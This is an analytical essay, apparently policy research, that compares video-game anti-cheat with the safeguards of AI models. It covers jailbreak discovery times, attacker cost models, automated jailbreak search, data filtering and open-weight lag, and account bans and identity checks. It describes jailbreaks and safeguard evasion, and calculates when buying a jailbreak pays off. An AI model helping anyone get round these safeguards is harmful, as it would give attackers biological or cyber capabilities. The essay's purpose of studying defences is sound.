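AISI's tests are useful because the same organisation attacks the models of several companies. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in the first system, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the second.

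The 40-fold figure compares two different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes by applying a weakness that was already public, but needed seven hours to discover a new jailbreak for the second. The comparison shows that the second system had closed off known attacks, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that discovering a jailbreak became 40 times as hard. It also rests on only one measurement for each system.

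A comparison within one model is better evidence. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The model was equally capable in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from the safeguards its developer had added for biology. Riot's two games offer a similar comparison, since bootkits are less popular in the one that requires Secure Boot. However, biology may also be easier to protect because a provider can block more when few ordinary users need the information.

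The gaps between companies are also wide. Davies said his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. AISI attributes this mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so a provider can't rely on greater capability to make its model secure.

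AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, and the first development times it published for 2026 are not much longer. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

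The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 does not show that the defences have stopped improving. The two tests covered different subjects, and AISI does not name the system that took seven hours. Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric", says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress. If attackers with better tools still need six hours, the safeguard may be stronger than one that took a less experienced team seven.

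OpenAI has since strengthened the model itself as well as the classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with known types of cybersecurity jailbreak, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates count only the model's own refusals, not other safeguards. OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds to catch fixes that have stopped working, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. It expects the new protections to interrupt more legitimate work at first than it would like.

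These are OpenAI's own tests, and a fixed set of jailbreaks can't show how well the model would resist attackers who adapt. AISI's hours of testing are better for that purpose, though there are far fewer of them.

### What an expert hour is worth

Kernel anti-cheat and classifiers each make many different attacks harder to discover. Part of the evidence for games is that cheats were much more expensive in games with stronger anti-cheat. For models, the effort of finding an attack is measured only in hours, and converting those hours into money takes some guesswork.

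The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The top of that range is about $108 an hour, assuming 1,800 working hours a year.

| Search | Hours | Cost at $108 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier system | 10 minutes | $18 |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | 6 | $650 |
| AISI, system released six months later | 7 | $760 |
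| Anthropic's newest trial, the successful participant | 30 | $3,250 |
| Anthropic's newest trial, all participants | 1,736 | $188,000 |

At these rates, even a well-protected model could be broken for less than the price of a good gaming computer, provided the attacker can hire someone as skilled as AISI's staff. Few people have those skills, and some at AISI have turned down offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies. A criminal group might find nobody willing to do the work at any price it could afford, although a hobbyist with the same skills might do it for free.

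The sums also leave out the value of the tools and ideas that the institute can reuse from years of attacking leading models. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The table is therefore better for comparing systems that the same people attacked than for predicting what a jailbreak would cost on a forum.

Cheat prices are also imperfect, but many buyers and sellers set them by risking their own money. If a defence stops working, competition should eventually bring the price down. An estimate in expert hours has no such market to correct it, and it can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a better method.

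### When software does the searching

Automation could quickly lower the cost of finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also use automated search to find weaknesses before release, but an attacker who buys computing power instead of expert time may no longer need rare skills.

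Independent tests from June 2026 show progress, but some attacks still succeed. AI4I (2026) had a model attack two Claude models without help from human experts. Its strongest attack succeeded for 11.5% of the harmful goals on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. Unchanging public attacks had a 0% success rate on Fable 5. Across the whole study, the attacking model obtained 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Each answer met only one harmful goal, so these were not universal jailbreaks.

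People now write game cheats with AI too, but AI doesn't make a DMA device cheaper. A jailbreak needs only an ordinary computer, so no comparable hardware cost keeps its price from falling.

Since jailbreaks also need little upkeep, the cost per use depends mainly on how soon the provider stops them. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work and costs $760. If people use it 10,000 times, that is less than 8 cents per use, but if the provider stops it after ten uses, it is $76 per use.

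Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so its stated goal for Fable 5 is to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, the company now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and looks for attacks spread across many requests.

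## Keeping the secret off the attacker's machine

A classifier has to stop a model from revealing something it can produce. Game companies can sometimes take a simpler approach and keep the information or the decision off the player's computer. A cheat then has nothing to read or falsify, so the company doesn't need to detect it.

### Letting the server decide

A server that calculates the match itself can reject impossible actions, such as running faster than the rules allow. *Countering the ever-evolving scourge of cheating in games* (2024), an overview from the company that sells the anti-cheat product FairFight, calls this approach "server authority".

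Alangari and Alharbi describe how Lehtonen tested the idea on a small online guessing game. In the first version, the client worked out who had won and told the server, so a cheater could win by altering or resending a single message. In the second, the server worked out the result itself, and this attack no longer worked. Lehtonen gives this approach four points out of four for resistance to tampering, compared with three for a kernel driver and one for scanning for known cheats. It gets only two for ease of implementation and two for overhead, because the server has to simulate or check every action. The scores are one person's judgement, but they fit what happened in Rainbow Six Siege, where moving such checks to the server stopped every cheat that relied on the client making them.

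Server authority has two gaps. The server can check whether a shot was possible, but not whether a person or a program aimed it. And a server that calculates everything itself may still send each client every opponent's position, which is enough for a wallhack to work.

### Fog of war in Valorant

Riot tried to close the second gap in Valorant with a system it calls fog of war. Paul Chamberlain, the game's anti-cheat lead at launch, said he built it after a producer asked him why League of Legends had no problem with wallhacks. It had none because its server withholds an enemy's position until the client needs to display it. Working out who can see whom is much harder in Valorant, because League of Legends shows a map from above, while Valorant is a shooter with walls, ledges and doorways in three dimensions.

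In Chamberlain's first prototype, the server drew a straight line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent and sent the opponent's position only if nothing blocked the line. This failed whenever a corner hid the centre of a character but not an arm. He then tried ten lines per opponent, which still missed some cases and was too slow. A ten-player match needed more than 350 visibility checks, or over 3,500 lines, for each of the 128 updates the servers were meant to send every second. The finished system works in four steps.

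1. Before a match, Riot divides the map into cells and calculates which cells can see which others. The server keeps the results in a table.
2. During the match, the server looks up whether a player's cell can see the cells an opponent occupies or is about to enter.
3. If it can't, the server stops sending the opponent's position and tells the client to hide the character.
4. Once the cells can see each other, the server sends the position again, along with anything the client missed.

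The fourth step caused many of the bugs. An opponent who began to defuse a bomb while hidden would come into view standing normally, because the client had never received the message that started the animation. Riot's engineers had to build a general way for the client to catch up. Looking up a value in a table is much faster than drawing lines, and the share of the server's time spent on fog of war fell from about 50% in the prototype to less than 2%. The system also reduces network traffic.

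### What a wallhack can still show

The server has to send a position slightly early, because a message takes time to arrive. Otherwise an opponent would appear out of nowhere after stepping around a corner. The server therefore extends the space a character occupies in the direction of movement:

extra distance = speed × look-ahead time

The look-ahead time has to be longer than the expected network delay. If a character runs at 6 metres a second and the look-ahead time is 150 milliseconds, the server treats the character as reaching 0.9 metres further than it does, and a wallhack can show an opponent about 150 milliseconds before he comes into view. The warning is often longer in practice because the table counts two cells as visible to each other if any part of one is visible from any part of the other, and because an opponent who has just gone out of sight stays in the data for a short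 time.

Sound also leaks information, because the client has to know roughly where footsteps come from to play them from the right direction. Chamberlain found a bug in which one character's jump left an inaudible sound looping, so the server kept treating her as relevant to other players for much longer than it should have.

In all these cases, Riot sends the position when in doubt, because wrongly withholding it could make an honest player lose the fight. Anthropic's classifiers instead err on the side of blocking, so they also block requests that are probably harmless.

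Chamberlain built wallhacks to test the system and set up a dashboard showing how long opponents stay visible to the client. He reports a drastic reduction but gives no figures. Fog of war did not keep cheat developers away. PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* reported both types of cheat during the test period before release. People still pay thousands of dollars for DMA devices that read Valorant's memory, so the data that remains there must be worth something to them.

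Fog of war doesn't stop aimbots, since they need only the positions of opponents the player can already see. It also doesn't stop scripts, which work with information the client legitimately has. League of Legends had fog of war before Valorant did, yet scripters were once in 4.4% of its ranked games.

Fog of war makes every wallhack less useful, including those Riot has never seen, though it doesn't make them much harder to write. The effect persists when a cheat developer releases a new version. The developer can only look for mistakes in Riot's visibility rules.

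### Machines the player doesn't control

Some information has to reach the player's machine, but a company can still hide it from the player if part of the machine is outside his control. BlackMirror, a research prototype that Alangari and Alharbi review, stores the positions of everything in the shooter Quake II in a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't read. It sends the graphics card only what the player should see. This stopped ordinary wallhacks from working and added a measurable but tolerable delay.

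Consoles apply the same principle to the whole machine. Sony and Microsoft decide which programs run on a PlayStation or an Xbox, and both consoles restrict which parts of memory a plugged-in device can read. According to Chavez, DMA cheats are "virtually nonexistent" on consoles.

Cheating on consoles has moved to the controller instead. Console shooters help players aim, because a joystick is less precise than a mouse. A cheater can use a device that makes a mouse look like a controller to the console, and so get the aiming help as well as the mouse's precision. Riot had no data on this kind of cheating when it prepared Valorant for consoles, so its staff cheated in internal test matches to produce examples for its detection software. Riot has also tried ending a match and notifying the players rather than issuing a ban.

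Riot hasn't published the number of console cheaters, so nobody outside the company can say whether consoles have fewer cheaters than PCs or only different ones. Console cheats are certainly less powerful, because a device that imitates a controller can improve a player's aim but can't show an opponent behind a wall.

Like console cheaters, jailbreakers control only the input, which the provider can't close because honest users need it too. But jailbreakers can request anything the model is able to write, whereas a controller only lets a player move and shoot.

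### The knowledge inside a hosted model

Providers of hosted models have always had server authority, but fog of war is much harder to copy. Valorant's server keeps player positions in one place and uses a fixed geometric rule to decide who receives them, and nothing a player types can change that rule. In a language model, the parameters that hold dangerous knowledge also produce the answers, and no table lists which user may see which fact. A classifier adds a separate check, but it has to judge meaning, which is much less exact than checking line of sight.

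The closest equivalent to not sending the position is a model that lacks the knowledge. A provider can get there in three ways.

- Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model trains on it.
- Unlearning takes a finished model and trains it further, so that it does badly on a dangerous subject.
- The provider can also give the public a weaker model and keep the stronger one for vetted users.

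If the knowledge is truly missing from the model, a jailbreak can't bring it out. Removing it would also protect an open-weight model, which has no other lasting safeguard. But unlike an opponent's position, which exists only on the game's server, most dangerous knowledge is also available in papers and manuals. An attacker can paste a missing paper into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look it up. Removal then helps only if the attacker doesn't know what to look for or the model can't make good use of the material.

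Unlearning also trains a model to give bad answers on the subject, which it can learn to do while much of the knowledge stays in its parameters. Asking the model questions isn't enough to detect this, so a tester has to try to bring the knowledge back, for example with a short round of training on related texts. Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it, so hidden knowledge is less of a problem there than in an open-weight model, but an unusual prompt might still retrieve it.

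### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested data filtering directly in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

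Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removed data. For each of several recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, each version got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
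| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the data raised the model's task failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who can run the model on several targets will hardly notice the difference.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) supports this. AISI tested the released model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to a restricted group. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Because AISI had no unfiltered version for comparison, the result is only weak evidence of how much the filtering achieved, but it is strong evidence of how much ability was left.

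The most likely reason is that writing an exploit depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filtering also came late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3 and kept whatever that model had already learned about security. Filtering from the beginning might achieve more, and filtering might work better for subjects that depend on specific facts, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. Moonshot's test can't settle either question because it covers one model and one subject, and Moonshot designed and ran it. Maier calls such a with-and-without comparison rare, and other developers would need to publish their own before anyone could say where filtering works.

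### When the attacker owns the machine

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full control of the model and the machine it runs on, as PC gamers had over their games before anti-cheat. The developer's monitoring, classifiers and bans no longer apply to that copy, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, stresses that this loss is permanent. A game company, by contrast, can refuse to let an outdated client connect.

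Attackers often don't need to train away the refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI between 64% and 100% of the time, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same attacks never worked on Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI had similar results with other open-weight models.

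GLM-5.3 also shows how long withholding a model helps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. According to Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases in a row and at roughly $1,000 each.

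### How long a hosted safeguard matters

Once an open-weight model can do what a hosted model can, an attacker no longer has to get past the hosted model's safeguards. The lag between the two is therefore a rough upper limit on how long those safeguards can keep a given ability from a determined attacker.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag like this:

lag = day the parameters became public − first day a publicly available closed model had the same score

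On 3 December 2026, he put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The lag on the day of release is more useful for judging safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after that model came out, and the other 29 of the 93 days passed after Kimi was already available to download. By the same scores, Kimi had overtaken the original Fable 5 within 148 days of Fable 5's launch. Whatever Fable 5's classifiers protected, they protected it for at most about five months before an open-weight model was at least as capable overall.

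Open-weight models generally lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests in October 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks.

| Source | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average | About 3 months |
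| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

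These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, and found in December that the gap had stayed about the same since. The rows also come from different tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little.

The limit affects how much a jailbreak is worth:

highest price worth paying = value of the ability per month × months until an open-weight model has it

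Suppose an ability is worth $2,000 a month to a criminal group, and an open-weight model will offer it in five months. A jailbreak that unlocks the ability now is worth up to $10,000, falling to $2,000 when one month is left. At AISI's rates of pay, its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 cost about $650, so a group with similar skills would profit from jailbreaking the model until about ten days before the open-weight model catches up. If finding a jailbreak took the 1,736 hours that all participants spent in Anthropic's newest trial, it would cost about $188,000 at the same rates, and the group would wait. A safeguard only has to make finding a jailbreak cost more than the group would lose by waiting a few months.

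However, the limit isn't exact. It applies to one level of ability, and each new hosted model starts another period in which its safeguards matter. Models with similar benchmark scores may also differ greatly in the one skill an attacker wants. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects, and the lag in biology could be longer, especially if developers of open-weight models filter out the relevant data.

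Such a model can also be hard to run. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and an attacker who rents it from a hosting company again has a provider that could watch for misuse. However, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading ones within a year. Renting is also inexpensive. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it compared.

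How much defenders can do with the months they gain depends on the threat. Users of Mythos Preview could get software flaws fixed before attackers had a similar model, and a flaw stays fixed after that lead ends. A few months' warning of a new way to make a pathogen would help much less, because vaccines and detection systems usually take longer than that to develop.

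## Making each new account cost something

Online games and hosted models require an account, which the company can close, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model without one. A ban hurts less when it is easier to come back. Koskinas concedes that Valorant, which is free and has almost no barrier to entry, has no truly permanent bans. He says that even with the best methods for recognising a computer, Vanguard can keep a determined cheater out for only a little while. Writing as mirageofpenguins in 2024, he said that free games run into unwinnable problems when bans don't last.

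A banned player can register again, buy an account or steal one, and will usually take the cheapest route:

price of coming back = cheapest new, bought or stolen account + cost of hiding other identifiers

The other identifiers may be tied to the player's computer, phone or legal identity. Making registration more expensive raises the price of returning after a ban, but only until it is cheaper to buy or steal an account.

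### Accounts, computers and phone numbers

In a paid game, a new account costs at least as much as another copy, which is why cheaters stocked up when a studio sold copies for $3. A free game can only make the player spend time. Chavez says a banned Valorant cheater has to disguise the computer, create an account and play through the tutorial again, which he calls a bit tedious for someone who does it repeatedly.

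Account sellers take over some of that work. In League of Legends, they use bots to supply accounts to scripters and to boosters, whom players pay to help them climb the rankings. Riot deleted 3.5 million bot accounts that had not yet been sold. At the rate Riot was banning cheaters after Vanguard arrived, those accounts could have replaced every banned account for about five years, though boosters would have bought some of them.

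Vanguard had already shut out most of the bots that sellers would have needed to rebuild their stock, so Vanguard and the deletion together probably did more than either could have done alone. Riot hasn't published account prices from before and after the deletion, which would show how much harder replacements became to find.

A hardware ban is meant to stop a banned player from using a new account on the same computer. The anti-cheat software reads identifiers from the computer's parts and blocks new accounts that use a machine with the same identifiers. Cheaters get around this by replacing parts or running software that reports false identifiers. Riot makes some suspicious players turn on the TPM, partly because its identity is hard to change. Hardware bans also affect some innocent League of Legends players who borrowed or bought a banned computer, and Riot has to unlock their accounts.

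Many online services ask new users for a phone number, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the confirmation code for a buyer for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these fees for more than 500 platforms, including games. In the year to July 2025, one confirmation cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

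They also tried to confirm fake American Facebook accounts. This worked 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another, largely because many platforms recognise and reject virtual phone numbers. If a buyer pays for failed attempts too,

price of a working account = price of one confirmation ÷ share that work

At the average American price, that is $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Rejecting virtual numbers can therefore make an account about four times as expensive, but the price still hardly matters to someone who needs only a few accounts.

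Buyers can also choose the country where an account is registered. The Cambridge team points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing its origin. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, so people who want to look local need a local number. That may be part of why confirmations cost around a dollar on those two services and about ten cents on X or Instagram.

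### National identities, foreign servers and internet cafés

South Korea requires a national identity number for online gaming, so Riot can ban a person there instead of an account or a computer. Koskinas calls this "remarkably effective" at keeping cheaters out for longer, because they have to buy a new identity to return. He gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound. An email address is free and a phone confirmation costs cents, but few people will sell an identity that the state issues only once. Some of the identities on sale probably belong to people who never agreed to the sale, and losing control of an identity number is worse than losing a game account.

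China also has identity requirements, but Riot sees many cheaters there get around them. They use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their traffic appear to come from another country, to play on servers elsewhere in Asia that have no such requirements. Anyone willing to accept a slower connection can therefore come back as easily as the least strict country within reach allows. Riot was working on better ways to recognise where players connect from.

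Riot exempts internet cafés from hardware bans because a ban on one cheater would lock out everyone who used the same machine later. In Turkey, earlier customers or the owners had installed cheats on many café computers, and the exemption protected people who used those cheats. Riot has begun to withdraw the exemption from cafés where this keeps happening. Doing so also punishes honest customers, but it gives owners a reason to keep cheats off their machines.

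### When theft becomes the cheap way back

Riot reverses 4% of Valorant's cheating bans because the account had been stolen. It banned more than 3.6 million accounts for cheating in the game's first four years, so if that share held throughout, it reversed about 144,000 of those bans because of theft. The number of stolen accounts it banned is probably higher, since owners who have stopped playing may never notice the ban or ask Riot to lift it.

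Thieves mostly rely on passwords that players reused and that leaked from other websites. Chavez says stealing an account this way is less tedious for a cheater than setting up a new one. Account sharing makes theft harder to prove, because Riot can't always tell who first owned an account that several people have used for years.

A well-meant measure can encourage account theft. Suppose, with invented prices, that a new account costs a cheater $20 in money and time, and a stolen one costs $30.

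| Measure | New account | Stolen account | Price of coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $30 | $20 |
| Identity check at registration | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Two-factor login | $20 | $150 | $20 |
| Both | $100 | $150 | $100 |

The identity check alone adds only $10 to the price of returning, and an honest player now loses an account each time the cheater returns. Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, doesn't affect this cheater unless the company also makes registration more expensive. Together, the two measures raise the price fivefold.

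The evidence shows that cheaters steal accounts when that is easier than getting new ones. How many switched to theft because of a particular measure is unknown, since Riot hasn't published the share of stolen accounts before and after it made new accounts harder to get.

### Banned accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic

Users of hosted models replace accounts in much the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one or more Russian-speaking malware developers who signed up with temporary email addresses. They used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to their code, then abandoned it and opened another. Banning any one of these accounts would not have hindered them, because they had already finished with it. But OpenAI recognised the activity across accounts and closed all of them.

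In the largest public example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for copying its abilities. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

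That is about 670 exchanges per account. Even if every account had cost $20 and Anthropic had banned them all, replacing them would have added only about 3 cents to the cost of each exchange. Anthropic had more success linking the accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic used details of the requests to trace them to particular researchers.

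Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts, relays the company's appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
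|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The nearly eightfold rise in bans in early 2026 doesn't mean that eight times as many people misused Claude. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can receive 20,000 bans, and cheap replacement accounts raise the count further. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Claude gained users too, and Anthropic may have improved its detection. The company doesn't break the total down by cause.

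Attackers can steal access that someone else has paid for. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that hackers increasingly target AI accounts, and that researchers found what was allegedly a collection of login details for 20 million ChatGPT accounts. Companies that build a model into their own software use API keys, strings of characters that identify the paying customer. Anyone who copies a key can send requests at the owner's expense, and Microsoft has gone to court over a group that traded in such access. Banning a stolen key cuts off its owner, while the thief moves on to another key.

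### What repeated attempts cost

The effect of bans on someone searching for a jailbreak depends on how often an attempt costs them the account:

expected cost = attempts × (cost of one attempt + chance of a ban per attempt × price of a replacement)

The table leaves out the cost of the attempts themselves and uses the 3,000 trials from the earlier example. The $20 is roughly the price of one month on a paid plan, and the $200 is an invented price for an account with a verified identity.

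| Replacement account | Ban after 0.1% of attempts | Ban after 1% | Ban after 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone confirmation, $0.10 | $0.30 | $3 | $30 |
| Paid account, $20 | $60 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Verified identity, $200 | $600 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Accounts lost | 3 | 30 | 300 |

An attacker's losses from bans depend on the chance of a ban multiplied by the price of an account, so better detection achieves little while accounts are cheap. Raising the chance of a ban from 1% to 10% costs an attacker with ten-cent accounts another $27, and one with $200 identities another $54,000. The criminal group that would pay up to $10,000 for a jailbreak five months before an open-weight model catches up would go ahead unless identities cost $200 and the chance of a ban was 10%.

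Attackers can reduce these costs by testing fewer prompts where the provider can see them. In the most expensive case, a group that tests its first 2,900 prompts on an open-weight model and only the last 100 on the hosted one loses ten accounts and spends $2,000. That brings it back within its budget only if results on one model are a good guide to the other, and the 2025 tests of forum prompts showed that they often aren't.

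Providers can make a flagged attempt more expensive by linking accounts that share a payment card. If an attacker runs 20 accounts at $20 each on one card, and a single flagged attempt lets the provider close them all, that attempt costs the attacker $400 instead of $20. The attacker can use a different card for each account, but then has to buy or steal the cards.

### Identity checks

Providers began asking for identity documents in 2025. OpenAI introduced its first requirement that April, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. It applied to organisations that wanted the newest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to involve a photo ID from a permitted country and to tie each developer to one organisation, which would make it harder for a banned customer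 to return under another company's name.

Anthropic followed in April 2026 with identity checks on some Claude users, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked for ID when they open certain features or during routine checks. They have to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or photographs, so a leaked image of someone's passport shouldn't be enough to pass.

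These checks could have an effect like South Korea's, but only if the provider keeps a record of banned people and refuses them new accounts. The checks also don't cover everyone, so an attacker who can do the same work from an unchecked account has no reason to buy an identity. And they verify only the person who opens the account, who can then sell the login.

After discovering the campaigns by the three Chinese companies, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts had used these routes most often. Like Riot's exemption for cafés, the easier terms for these accounts existed for good reasons but also attracted people who wanted to avoid the ordinary terms.

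### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Identity checks can also let users earn more access. Security professionals need help with tasks that look like attacks, such as testing whether someone could exploit a flaw. If a provider can recognise these professionals, it can loosen safeguards for them and stay strict with everyone else.

Anthropic initially limited access to selected organisations, while OpenAI also admitted individuals. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic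 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

Both companies now use tiers. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms for Claude.

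| Tier | Open to | Main checks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, plus a paid plan and a physical security key for individuals | Defensive work with the general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Review of the organisation | Specialised models for developing and testing exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
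| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised attacks on systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids |

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time for ordinary users and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model but not the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, did so 95.0% of the time. A criminal with a Red account doesn't need a jailbreak for these requests, so criminals should be willing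 to pay at least as much for a stolen Red account as for a jailbreak.

This makes account theft the weak point. If attackers had a 1% chance each year of taking over an account at any one member organisation, a programme with 50 members would have about a 39% chance of at least one takeover a year. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* counts 2,000 approved organisations, and at the same rate about 20 of them would lose an account every year. The 1% is invented, but a wider programme will need better-protected accounts to stay as safe as a narrow one.

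Both companies have responded to this risk. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July 2026 that individual members would have to log in with a key stored in a physical device, which a thief can't copy remotely. OpenAI sold a pair of these devices for $68. Its Daybreak help page says that GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen login shouldn't work from anywhere else. Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days. A thief who copies a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in this tier on 15 December 2026.

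### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

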